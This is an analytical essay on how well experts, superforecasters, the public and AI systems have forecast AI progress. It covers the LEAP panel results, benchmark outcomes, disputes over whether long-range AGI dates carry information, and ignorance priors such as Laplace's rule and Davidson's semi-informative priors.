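AI Digest's respondents selected themselves, and nobody asked superforecasters or the public the same questions. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which FRI launched in June 2025, partly solves both problems. About once a month, FRI asks experts, superforecasters and members of the public the same five or six questions about AI, and it plans to continue for at least three years. Some forecasts can be checked within months, and others are about 2040 or later.

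### Who is on the panel

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that 339 experts completed at least one of the first three surveys: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. The panel also has 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public, mostly people who had worked hard on FRI's earlier studies. FRI looked for experts a policymaker would be likely to consult, whereas AI Impacts invites anyone who recently published at certain venues.

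Panelists have more reason to try hard than AI Impacts' respondents did. FRI pays experts $2,000 for a full year and awards prizes for accuracy under proper scoring rules. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey, the median superforecaster 90 and the median member of the public 29.

Only about 7% of the roughly 4,000 experts on FRI's lists took part. About 28% of the respondents had ties to effective altruism, compared with 14% of the people FRI first set out to invite. Just 8% worked at a top AI lab, compared with 18% of that invited group. FRI weights the answers to correct for this, which hardly changes the results, but weighting can't correct for differences nobody measured. For instance, lab employees with time for a monthly survey may think differently from their colleagues.

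The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) has run at least ten waves of the panel. FRI's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers the ninth, which was about catastrophes and cybercrime. Its *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* covers the tenth, which was about AI's possible benefits. FRI does not seem to have published accuracy scores for the panel yet, so for now we can only compare the published medians with what happened.

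### Mathematics and programming

In the summer of 2025, panelists forecast the best FrontierMath score. In spring 2026, they forecast METR's task length at an 80% success rate, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The outcome for 2025 comes from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, and the FrontierMath score for September 2026 comes from Todd.

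| Question | Starting figure | Experts | Superforecasters | Public | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FrontierMath, end of 2025 | 19% | 31% | similar to experts | 27% | 40.7% |
| FrontierMath, end of 2027 | 19% | 55% | similar to experts | 38% | 94% by September 2026 |
| FrontierMath, end of 2030 | 19% | 75% | similar to experts | 50% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Task length, end of 2026 | 1.5 hours | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |

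On FrontierMath, the experts' forecasts were clearly more accurate than the public's but hardly more accurate than the superforecasters'. The experts foresaw 55% of the change during 2025, and the public foresaw 37%. Google's Gemini 2.5 exceeded the public's forecast within weeks, scoring 29% in August.

The experts' forecast for the end of 2025 was low but not badly wrong, since the median expert gave a 25% chance of a score above 41.3%. Their longer-range forecasts were much less accurate. The median expert gave only a 25% chance of a score above 93% by the end of 2030, and AI passed that score over four years early.

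About half a year earlier, AI Digest's respondents had forecast 40% for the same date, which was much closer. Part of the difference may come from the scores each group had seen. FRI gave the panel 19%, the best result from Epoch AI's own tests, while AI Digest's later respondents had seen OpenAI report a higher score for o3. One panelist wrote that o3 or o4-mini might already score well over 30% with enough computing power.

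Scores on a benchmark tend to rise slowly, then quickly, then slowly again as they approach 100%. The panelists' written explanations show that many of them agreed on this pattern but disagreed about where AI was in it. One panelist expected progress to speed up as scores approached 50%. Others thought the fastest progress was already over, with the score at 19%.

The median expert also underestimated progress on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. In late 2025 the median forecast was 14% for 2026 and 33% for the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed on 20 December.

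A reader commenting under that article points out that 33% meant five problems out of 15. The best earlier models had each solved one, and three between them. Luck matters with so few problems. A model that solves 14% of such problems on average would solve five or more out of 15 about 5% of the time, and taking the best of several models' scores makes a lucky result more likely. But Todd puts the best score at the end of 2025 at 53%, which would be eight out of 15, too many for luck to plausibly explain.

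### Task length, where the public nearly matched the experts

Panelists answered the task-length question between 20 April and 11 May 2026. On 8 May METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which more than doubled the record to 3 hours and 6 minutes. The new record already exceeded the public's forecast for the end of December, and a further 13% increase would exceed the other two forecasts.

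All three groups could have done better by extending the trend. In 2025 one panelist had read METR's results as a four- to tenfold increase each year, and Murphy and colleagues thought the true rate probably fell within that range. If the 80% figure grows at that rate from 1.5 hours on 20 April, it will reach between 4 and 7.5 hours by the end of the year. Todd forecast 6 hours, and in October he thought that forecast was on track.

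The public's forecast probably came so close to the experts' because everyone saw the same starting figure and roughly doubled it. When FRI instead asked for the year AI would manage eight-hour tasks, the median answers were 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public.

These dates are hard to reconcile with the forecasts for 2026. The public expected task length to double once in about eight months, and then only 1.4 more times in the next ten years. The experts expected 1.2 doublings in just over eight months and about as many again in the following three to four years. If task length kept growing even fourfold a year, AI would go from 3.1 hours to eight in about eight months. Perhaps panelists had specific reasons to expect a sudden slowdown. They may also have extended the trend when shown a recent figure, and relied on a general sense of difficulty when asked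 to name a year. That would resemble the AI Impacts surveys, where asking for a year rather than a probability changed the answer by more than a decade.

### How large is the expert edge?

Murphy and colleagues looked at 68 forecasts where a higher or lower number clearly meant faster progress. The public expected less progress than the experts in 71% of them and more in 21%, but the differences were usually modest. Ignoring ties, a randomly chosen expert expected faster progress than a randomly chosen member of the public about 58% of the time. Members of the public who had forecast well in other studies expected the same amount of AI progress as those who had forecast badly, so carelessness probably doesn't explain the gap.

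Experts and superforecasters mostly agreed, though by 2026 the superforecasters expected slightly more progress than the experts on some questions, including both of those about task length. In the 2022 tournament, they had expected less progress than the experts on every AI test. Perhaps they learned from the tournament's results, which FRI published in September 2025.

The question that best separates the experts from the superforecasters is what share of American ride-hailing trips driverless cars will provide, and the outcome is not yet known. The share was about 0.27% at the end of 2024. The experts' median forecast is 7% for 2027 and 20% for 2030, compared with 2% and 8% for the superforecasters and 5% and 12% for the public.

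One panelist extrapolated from the plan of Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, to grow from 1,500 cars to 3,500 by 2026. At that rate, Waymo alone would provide 1.4% of trips at the start of 2028 and 18% at the start of 2031. This trend is close to the superforecasters' forecast for 2027 and the experts' for 2030. On the benchmarks, a group could look well informed just by expecting fast progress. Here, the experts' 2027 forecast is well above the trend, so if it proves right, that would be better evidence that they know something the trend doesn't reflect.

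### Todd's scoring

Todd compared forecasts by AI experts, superforecasters, the public and company leaders with 18 months of progress. The AI experts did better than the superforecasters and the public, but he judged that all three groups had expected too little progress and that the company leaders had been slightly too optimistic.

Revenue was one of the clearest misses. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it was already $100 billion by July. Even *AI 2027* projected annualized revenue of only $38 billion for the largest AI company in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion.

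Another of Todd's examples is weaker than it looks. Most panelists expected AI to assist with 4% of work by the end of 2025, and the figure turned out to be 5.7%. But FRI had told them that the figure for November 2024 was 2%, based on an early draft of a study that later revised its estimate to about 4.1%. The panelists had therefore forecast a doubling. If the 5.7% is comparable with the revised estimate, AI use grew by only about 40%, and their forecast was too low because the starting figure they were given was too low.

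Todd also scored his own forecasts for the panel. Three were inside his ranges or on course to be, and two were much too low. He says his FrontierMath forecast was 32% by the end of 2026, and that he was more bullish than most. He probably means the end of 2025, because the panel question had no date in 2026 and the median expert expected 31% by the end of 2025. He also gave AI a 7% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by December 2027. The median expert on the panel gave 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040 for a weaker claim, that AI would solve one or substantially help to. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution came in September 2026.

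Todd attributes his early errors partly to uncertainty about the pace of AI progress. Progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster trend would last. He therefore often put his forecast halfway between the fast trend and the slow one, but the fast one continued.

That can be sound reasoning. Suppose the slow trend leads to a score of 30% and the fast one to 70%, and the two are equally likely. A forecast of 50% is sensible, but it is sure to be wrong by 20 points, and every other forecast that depends on the same trend will miss in the same direction. When many forecasts turn out too low, they may therefore share a single error. To avoid overconfidence, a forecaster has to give ranges that include both trends.

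The other cause was that Todd had added percentage points where he should have multiplied. On a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2% to 4% is as large as a rise from 10% to 20%, because both are doublings. Someone who sees a score rise from 2% to 4%, and expects the same progress to take it from 10% to only 12%, will make a forecast that is much too low.

This lesson needs care near the top of the scale, as FrontierMath shows. The best score rose from about 1% in June 2024 to 19% in April 2025. A forecaster could have extended that rise in three ways:

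| Method | End of 2025 | September 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Add the same number of points each month | 34% | 50% |
| Multiply the score by the same factor each month | over 100% | over 100% |
| Multiply the odds by the same factor each month | 77% | 98% |
| Actual score | 40.7% | 94% |

The odds are the share of problems solved divided by the share not solved, p/(1 − p). If they grow by a constant factor, the score follows an S-shaped curve and never passes 100%. This method was nearly right for September 2026 but far too high for the end of 2025. The straight line was closer for that earlier date, and the median expert's forecast of 31% was almost as close. All three methods start from only two scores, so we can't conclude which is best. But the experts' forecast of 55% for the end of 2027 was lower than even the straight line's 78%.

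Todd's rule of thumb is that when company leaders said something would happen in six months, it happened in six to 18. That is a good record for people whom many had dismissed as salesmen, but Todd worked out the rule afterwards from the same 18 months. Some of the best-known claims are also about longer periods. In January 2025 Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that by 2026 or 2027 AI would be "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" (quoted by Murphy and colleagues). If Todd's factor of up to three applied to longer forecasts, something predicted in three years could take anywhere from three to nine.

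Todd chose which forecasts to score, and the finding that others underestimated AI fits his own view, since he had argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030. He also chose many forecasts about mathematics, software and revenue, the areas that moved fastest. Forecasts about physical tasks might have included more that were too early. He says that most forecasters rightly expected little effect on GDP or employment by now.

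In August 2026 the newsletter Planned Obsolescence (2026) published another self-assessment, of ten predictions from January about what AI would do by the end of the year. Five had been given an 80% chance of coming true and five a 20% chance. By mid-August AI had finished a Pokémon game and solved the hardest problem at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and had probably made a simple visual novel. It was unclear whether AI could write a paper good enough for a top mathematics journal, and AI was still far from able to organise a wedding.

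With about 60% of the period gone, three or four of the ten milestones had happened. The forecasts implied between three and four by then, assuming a steady chance throughout, so the count doesn't support the newsletter's conclusion that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than predicted. That conclusion is based more on how far progress in mathematics had exceeded the forecasts.

### The panel's dates for AGI

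In spring 2026 FRI asked how likely it was that more than half of the panel's experts would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. It defined AGI as a commercial system that beats a top-10% professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave this an 80% chance. If it happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, and their median year was 2047.

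The 2050 date leaves out the 20% chance that it doesn't happen this century. Multiplying each probability by 80% gives the overall chance by each year, at least roughly, since the medians come from different people. Laplace's rule, counting from 1956, gives a baseline:

| By | Median expert | Laplace's rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2039 | 20% | 15% |
| 2050 | 40% | 25% |
| 2065 | 60% | 35% |
| 2100 | 80% | 51% |

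On these figures, the overall chance reaches 50% in about 2057. For the next 13 years, the experts' forecast barely differs from the rule's. If the panel agrees by 2039 that AGI exists, the experts will have scored about 0.4 bits better than the rule; otherwise, they will have scored about 0.1 bits worse. The two forecasts differ much more after 2050, when few of the forecasters will still be working.

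These experts expect AGI later than the researchers in the AI Impacts survey, who gave 2042 for HLMI, and much later than AI Digest's respondents, who gave 2030. The panel's AGI should come before HLMI, because HLMI includes physical tasks and the panel's AGI does not. But FRI's definition is more demanding in other ways, since AI has to beat excellent professionals and a majority of the panel has to agree that it does. Even so, these dates seem to depend as much on who is asked, and how, as on the technology.

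Murphy and colleagues split the variation in the experts' forecasts of AI-assisted work into each expert's own uncertainty and the disagreement between experts. Disagreement made up a larger share at longer range, rising from 35% for 2025 to 47% for 2030.

Because the panel keeps the same members, it can show people changing their minds, which the AI Impacts surveys mostly can't. FRI has twice asked how important AI will be by 2040 on a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver, where credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. Over nine months, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which closed about half the gap between the two groups. The public's average rose only from 7.18 to 7.25. Most respondents moved by less than one level.

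### A share of votes reported as a probability

One of the panel's most quoted results came from a misreading of the question. FRI described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by 2030, and asked the experts what share of the panel would choose each one, at the end of 2030, as the best description of what had happened. In the rapid scenario, AI matches or surpasses the best people in most areas, and robots do many household tasks faster and more reliably than most people. The average answer for this scenario was 23%. Murphy and colleagues reported this as the average expert's probability that the scenario would happen.

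A share of votes is different from a probability. A pollster who expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote may be 90% sure that the candidate will win. An expert who is certain that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" would answer 23%, but would see no chance that most of the panel will choose it. Another expert might think there is a 60% chance that everyone will choose it and a 40% chance that nobody will. That expert could reasonably answer either 60%, which is the average share, or 100%, which is the most likely share.

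After criticism from readers, including the blogger titotal, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) corrected both the paper and its launch post, *Introducing LEAP*. The correction matters because, if the 23% had been a probability, the experts would have given the rapid scenario a higher chance by 2030 than they later gave AGI, as FRI defined it in 2026, by 2039. Yet the rapid scenario is in most respects harder to reach than that AGI, since it includes physical work.

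Readers also objected to the scenarios, because even "slow" progress required AI that could handle about half of eight-hour freelance coding jobs and robots that could load dishwashers. Someone who expected less could still choose "slow" as the best match, but the label may have made that much progress seem like the minimum. The AGI question avoids the first problem because respondents give a probability directly, though it still depends on what the panel will think.

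### AI systems that forecast

AI systems have themselves become good at short-range forecasting. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) runs ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares them with superforecasters on general questions, including ones from prediction markets. In July 2026, FRI's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. But FRI had last collected superforecasters' answers in 2024, so it had to estimate how superforecasters would have done on newer questions.

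Direct contests give a similar result. On 5 September an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. In a separate contest, ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be chance (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). In spring 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points.

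A good general forecasting record doesn't guarantee good forecasts about AI, as the superforecasters of 2022 showed. It also may not carry over to the questions that matter most for policy, such as how a new law would change the chance of an event. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that when FRI tested such conditional questions about a year ago, AI systems did significantly worse on them than on ordinary ones.

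AI forecasters have one advantage over people because they can practice on past events. Their developers can give them only information from before an event, check the forecast, adjust the system and try again. They get quick feedback many times over, which experts on human-level AI never do. But this method works properly only for events that the underlying model didn't learn about in training, so most of the practice is on questions a few months ahead.

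## Arguments for and against treating long-range dates as "no idea"

AI forecasters can practice on past events, but no person or program has ever been able to practice on the arrival of human-level AI. This is one of four premises behind the view that long-range dates amount to "no idea":

- Forecasters improve through feedback, and nobody gets timely feedback on dates decades away.
- Building AI and forecasting it are different skills.
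- No past events are similar enough to human-level AI to show how long it should take.
- The dates change with the wording of the question and with the news.

All four are largely true. People disagree mainly about how much follows from them.

### Feedback, skill and wording

Without feedback, we don't know how skilled the forecasters are, but they may still have some skill. Tetlock's nuclear specialists had never seen their 25-year forecasts scored either, yet they beat both the generalists and the base rate. AI researchers do get feedback on nearer questions, such as next year's benchmark scores, but in the 2022 tournament, people's accuracy on such questions was almost unrelated to their long-range views.

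Sarma and colleagues also cite Armstrong and Sotala's finding that experts' predicted dates were indistinguishable from other people's. That finding should not count as evidence, because the comparison depended on the spreadsheet error that Grace found in 2016.

In the 2022 tournament, AI experts gave the actual result a higher probability than superforecasters did on all four AI tests. This makes the difference between building AI and forecasting it less important. The researchers may still be poor forecasters, but we can't improve on their dates simply by asking people with a better general forecasting record.

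Alexander compares the effect of wording to a 2010 poll in which more people supported letting "gays" serve in the military than letting "homosexuals" serve. Small changes in wording mostly affect people who have no settled opinion, and most AI researchers probably had none about human-level AI. Even so, their answers fell within a limited range. In 2023 the two wordings gave about a 50% and a 20% chance of human-level AI by around 2050. That is a wide gap, but both figures are well above 2% and well below 95%.

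Changes in response to news are a weaker objection, because a good forecaster should revise a date after a surprise.

### Narayanan and Kapoor on the lack of similar events

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor developed the argument about similar events in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (AI as Normal Technology, July 2024). They discuss the chance that AI causes human extinction, not the date of human-level AI. They argue that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification, and that a forecaster can justify a probability in only three ways.

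One way to estimate a risk is to count similar past events, as car insurers do. For extinction caused by AI, people have suggested comparisons with the extinction of animal species, the Industrial Revolution and accidents with mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these shows whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, adds that counting the deaths AI has caused so far would probably give a very low risk, but that this estimate would apply only to today's technology.

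A forecast can also rest on a theory, but nobody has a theory of AI comparable to the one astronomers have for asteroid impacts. Astronomers have never seen an asteroid cause a global catastrophe, but they can extrapolate from the thousands of small impacts they have observed to large ones, and physics gives them a rough idea of how large an impact would have to be to cause a catastrophe.

That leaves judgement, which a forecaster can support with a good record on other questions. These judgements vary widely. In the 2022 tournament, the middle half of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 between 0.25% and 12%, while three-quarters of the superforecasters put it at 1% or less. Portfolio reports that the median researcher in AI Impacts' 2024 survey gave a 10% chance of extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power, up from 5% a year earlier. The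 AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving puts the chance that everyone dies at about 50% (Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*).

A good forecasting record is also weak evidence that someone estimates tiny probabilities accurately. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true chance of every event, except that one of them never gives a probability below 1%. They calculate that it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably, using the log score, that this forecaster is worse. This assumes that the two answer different questions. If they answered the same ones, luck would affect them alike and roughly 100,000 forecasts would be enough, but that is still far more forecasts about AI than anyone will ever score.

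This problem is smaller for dates of human-level AI, because the competing probabilities are not tiny. If the true chance on each question is 35%, a forecaster who says 35% has a 95% chance of outscoring one who says 50% after about 110 independent questions. AI milestones could supply that many questions, but the questions would be far from independent.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of AI milestones and think a good record on them is evidence of skill. They doubt dates for AGI because its definitions are either vague or too easy to meet. In 2024, Metaculus forecasters gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the forecast, but the question defined parity by results in graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science, which they thought meant little for policy. HLMI is demanding enough to matter, but it is hard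 to tell how close it is. As Sarma and colleagues point out, a system that beats people in 80% of areas could be very near human level or very far from it, depending on what the other 20% are.

### Replies to Narayanan and Kapoor

A 2024 episode of the podcast Doom Debates, *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy*, accused them of misunderstanding the basics of Bayesian reasoning, which treats a probability as a degree of belief and so can assign one to an event that has never happened. This criticism mostly doesn't apply, because they say they don't object to such probabilities in principle, only that these particular ones have too little support.

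Hickman (2024), who was a product manager at Metaculus, replied in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* that putting probabilities on long-run or unique events is useful in general and can be useful for policy. A rough probability can be useful if the people who use it know how rough it is and what it means. Narayanan and Kapoor give an example where the meaning was lost. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because she put the chance of an AI catastrophe at only 15%.

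The most important reply came from Aryeh Englander, a reader, in a comment on their newsletter, then called AI Snake Oil. Narayanan and Kapoor had written that restricting AI development was unnecessary and would probably increase the risk. They wanted policies that help even if the risk is negligible. Englander asked how they could be so confident about restrictions if nobody can estimate the risk, and whether policies shouldn't also help if the risk is high.

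Narayanan and Kapoor partly answer this in a footnote, where they put the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict freedom. That is a reasonable political principle, but it isn't evidence that the risk is low.

They also advise policymakers to ignore surveys that simply combine many researchers' guesses, which is how AI Impacts gets its dates. But a policymaker who follows this advice still has to assume something about when human-level AI will arrive, and will probably do so without writing it down.

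### Alexander's case against "we don't know"

In 2023, Alexander gave three reasons for not replacing forecasts of human-level AI with "we don't know". One was that earlier AI forecasts had contained some information, and he cited as evidence the correlation of 0.1 to 0.2 between the predicted and actual order of the milestones in the 2022 survey. But with only 32 milestones, chance often produces correlations of up to 0.35 in either direction, so this one is indistinguishable from zero.

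He also cited Metaculus, whose forecasts on AI questions had beaten Laplace's rule. That is better evidence, but most Metaculus questions run for about a month to a year. Tetlock's study of nuclear weapons supports his point better for long ranges, though its subject was very different. The 1972 poll of computer scientists also beat Laplace's rule, by about 0.3 bits, but that result rests on a single outcome.

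Alexander also argued that "better than literally zero information" is an easy standard to meet. Most people think human-level AI is more likely to arrive 20 years from now than 20 seconds from now, and that is already a forecast. He is right, but Laplace's rule implies the same thing, so this doesn't show that experts add any information.

He concluded more specifically that human-level AI would most likely arrive in 10 to 40 years. In 2023, Laplace's rule (counting from 1956) gave that period a 24% chance. A forecaster who gave it 50% would score about one bit better than the rule if human-level AI arrives in that period and 0.6 bits worse if it doesn't. A forecast like that is only a little more informative than having no idea.

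Alexander has since changed his dates. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, he gives a 25% chance by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045 that AI will be able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. Nearly half of that probability falls before 2033, when the 2023 range began. Part of the difference is that the 2023 range was for AI that can do everything people can, including physical work.

He also worried that people use "we don't know" as an excuse to believe what they prefer. Some reason that because AI isn't definitely coming soon, it must be far away, and others reason the reverse. This is a good reason to state a number, but Laplace's rule could supply one, so the argument doesn't show that the researchers know anything the rule leaves out.

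### Todd's middle position

Todd, in his review for 80,000 Hours, concluded that the forecasts can "neither rule out nor rule in AGI soon". He compared the years by which different groups gave AGI a 25% chance:

| Group | Date of forecast | 25% chance by | A weakness Todd lists |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI company leaders | January 2025 | 2026 | Incentive to exaggerate |
| Metaculus | January 2025 | 2027 | Unusually interested in AI |
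| Samotsvety | 2023 | about 2029 | Chosen partly for interest in AI |
| Published AI researchers | 2023 | about 2032 | Inconsistent answers |
| Superforecasters in the tournament | 2022 | 2047 | Less knowledge of AI |

The groups used different definitions, so they disagree less than the dates suggest. We can still compare their dates with Laplace's rule, which in 2022 would have given a 25% chance by about 2044. The superforecasters' date was close to that, so on this question they added little to the rule. The other groups made much bolder forecasts, which will look either much better or much worse than a forecast made in ignorance.

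Todd compares the situation to boarding a plane when 30% of experts say it will explode and 70% say it won't. A passenger shouldn't treat the lack of consensus as a reason to do nothing. One could object that this assumes the experts know something about planes. If they knew nothing, a sensible passenger would ignore them and look at how often planes explode, which is almost never. But AI has no such reassuring record. Someone who ignores every expert and uses Laplace's rule still gets about a one in five chance within two decades, so Todd's practical conclusion depends little on how much the experts know.

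### Should we move every date earlier?

Most forecasts have underestimated AI progress since 2021. In the summer of 2026, for example, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. Some readers might want to correct for this by moving every date earlier.

Alexander discussed two explanations for the misses on Astral Codex Ten in November 2026. Some experts think the misses amount to one large error about the general pace of AI from 2022 to 2026, and expect progress to return to a more normal pace later. Others think the usual method of good forecasters, starting from a historical base rate and adjusting it slightly, works badly for AI. If so, forecasters who reason from a big idea, such as that more computing power keeps making AI better, would keep making better predictions.

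The strength of the evidence for a lasting bias depends on how many of the forecasting errors are independent. Suppose biased forecasters underestimate progress 80% of the time and unbiased ones 50% of the time. If 20 independent forecasts were all too low, that would favour bias by about 12,000 to one. If all 20 depended on the same underlying pace of progress, they would count as one error, which favours bias by only 1.6 to one.

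A fairer count might use the separate periods that people forecast. Forecasts were too low in the 2021 contest, in the 2022 tournament and for much of 2026, but Epoch AI found that the benchmark forecasts for 2025 were mostly close. Three underestimates out of four also favour bias by about 1.6 to one, which is much weaker evidence than the long list of wrong forecasts suggests.

Even a one-time underestimate can justify an earlier date, though, because the unexpected progress has already happened. Suppose someone in 2022 thought that human-level AI required 20 more units of progress, expected one unit a year, and so predicted 2042. By 2026, AI has made eight units instead of four. The remaining 12 will take until 2038 if the pace falls back to one unit a year, or until 2032 if it stays at two.

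A forecaster should make this correction only once. AI Impacts' respondents already moved their HLMI date from 2059 to 2042 between 2022 and the end of 2024. Moving it again because of the surprises of 2023 would count them twice, so only events since the last survey are a reason to change its date.

The correction also shouldn't be the same for every kind of forecast. The worst underestimates were about mathematics, software and revenue, while Todd notes that most forecasts about GDP and employment were about right. Hanania argues in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology* that people who predicted rapid improvement in AI were right, but that the disruption others predicted hasn't arrived. Researchers even expected machines to do some physical tasks, such as folding laundry, too early, and HLMI requires those tasks too.

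Sarma and colleagues rate the general shift towards earlier dates as a highly robust signal and the dates themselves as a weak one. Their ratings reflect how consistent and independent the signals are, not how accurate they have been. They also warn that forecasters and AI companies share social networks, so several groups can make the same mistake. The shift is therefore a reason to take earlier dates seriously, but it doesn't show how much earlier the dates should be.

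In 2023, Alexander warned against correcting forecasts in only one direction. Some people argue that AI will arrive later than forecasters say because forecasters fall for hype, while others argue that it will arrive sooner because forecasters are too attached to the status quo. Alexander thought that most forecasters had already considered both biases, and that a reader's quick correction would probably make their forecasts worse. The record since then supports correcting short-range forecasts about software and mathematics, but nobody has a record of errors to use in correcting forecasts of HLMI.

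### What ignorance itself implies

Someone with no idea when human-level AI will arrive still has to give it some chance of arriving by any particular year. To estimate that chance, Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956 and learned only three things each year: how much work researchers had put into AI, how much computing power they had used, and whether AGI had arrived. He then asked what chance this person should give AGI of arriving by 2036.

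At the end of 2020, after 64 years without AGI, Laplace's rule gave a 20% chance (16/81) of AGI within the next 16 years. Davidson thinks this is too high because the rule starts out too optimistic, and 64 years of failure don't lower its forecast enough to correct for that. Applied at the start, the rule gives a 50% chance of success in the first year and 91% in the first ten, although ambitious research projects hardly ever succeed in their first year.

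He therefore replaced the 50% with a lower chance for the first year, written here as 1/N. After n years without success, the chance of success in the next m years becomes

m / (n + m + N − 1)

Laplace's rule is the case where N = 2. The formula gives a 50% chance of success within the first N − 1 years, so choosing N means guessing how long the project would have seemed likely to take at the start.

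Davidson estimated the first-year chance of AGI by comparing it with four kinds of past developments. One kind was ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field set out to build, and his 11 examples took a median of 75 years. Another kind, technologies that transformed work and society, suggests a longer wait because such technologies are rare. He settled on a first-year chance between 1/1,000 and 1/100, with 1/300 as his central estimate. The central estimate gives a 4% chance of AGI by 2036.

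Counting years ignores the growth of the field, since far more people work on AI now than in 1960. When Davidson counted researchers' years of work instead of calendar years, his central estimate rose to 8%, and when he counted growth in computing power, it rose to 15%. His overall estimate, which combines these methods and leaves some chance that AGI is impossible, was 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100. Other inputs he found plausible gave 1% to 18% by 2036.

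A reader commenting under *Grokking Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Epoch AI's explanation of the method, called the method useless because AI research never had a clear "first trial" whose chance of success one could estimate. The objection has some force, since Davidson himself says that the first-year chance matters more than any other input and that his arguments for it are fairly weak. But anyone who rejects his figure has to use another, and Laplace's 50% is harder to defend.

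A bigger limitation is that the method deliberately leaves out evidence about how close today's AI is to human level. Davidson presents his result as a starting point for people to adjust using such evidence. Anyone who regards ChatGPT and its successors as steps towards AGI should now give a higher figure than he did in 2021.

His most useful conclusion is that decades of failure are not a strong reason to expect decades more. If the yearly chance of AGI started at 1 in 300, the first 64 years without it reduced the chance for the next year only to 1 in 364. To give AGI much less than a 5% chance by 2036, someone would have to think that even at the start it looked likely to take hundreds or thousands of years.

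### Combining ignorance with the survey

By the end of 2024, 68 years had passed without HLMI since the Dartmouth conference of 1956. Laplace's rule therefore implies a chance of 18/(68 + 18 + 1), or about 21%, that it arrives by 2042. The researchers in AI Impacts' 2024 survey gave it 50% by the same year. Someone who can't decide between the two could weight them equally and get about 35%.

If HLMI arrives by 2042, the survey's forecast will score 1.27 bits better than the rule's. If it doesn't, the survey's will score 0.67 bits worse. If the true chance is q, the survey has the better expected score when

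1.27q > 0.67(1 − q)

which means when q is above about 34%. The researchers could therefore be much too confident and still do better than the rule. If the true chance were 40%, for instance, their 50% would be ten points too high, but the rule's 21% would be 19 points too low.

An equal mixture of the two sources is a safe choice under the log score. It gives each outcome at least half the probability that either source gave it, so it never scores more than one bit worse than the better source.

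The choice of ignorance prior matters as well:

| Ignorance prior | Chance of HLMI by 2042 | Mixed equally with the survey's 50% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Laplace's rule, counting from 2000 | 42% | 46% |
| Laplace's rule, counting from 1956 | 21% | 35% |
| First-year chance of 1/100, from 1956 | 10% | 30% |
| First-year chance of 1/300, from 1956 | 5% | 27% |
| First-year chance of 1/1,000, from 1956 | 2% | 26% |

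(The year 2000 is an alternative start that Davidson considered, because computing power comparable to the brain's became affordable around then.)

"No idea" can therefore mean anything from 2% to 42%, and people who say it seldom say which they mean. Most of these priors give a sizeable chance of HLMI within two decades, and the exceptions assume that HLMI had looked likely to take centuries. Anyone who gives the survey half the weight ends up with at least 25%, whichever prior they choose.

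The mixture also depends on using the survey's HLMI question. In response to the 2023 question about occupations, researchers gave human-level AI only a 20% chance of arriving by 2051. That is lower than the 29% from Laplace's rule, which takes into account only how long people have been trying to build it.

### Which decisions depend on the difference

The difference between 21% and 50% matters for some decisions and not for others. Suppose that a precaution pays off only if HLMI arrives by 2042. Whether it is worth $1 depends on how much it would save in that case:

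| Saving if HLMI arrives by 2042 | Chance needed | Laplace's rule (21%) | Mixture (35%) | Survey (50%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $10 | 10% | yes | yes | yes |
| $4 | 25% | no | yes | yes |
| $2.50 | 40% | no | no | yes |
| $1.50 | 67% | no | no | no |

Whether we believe the researchers' forecast or have no idea makes a difference only for precautions of moderate cost, not for the cheapest or the most expensive ones.

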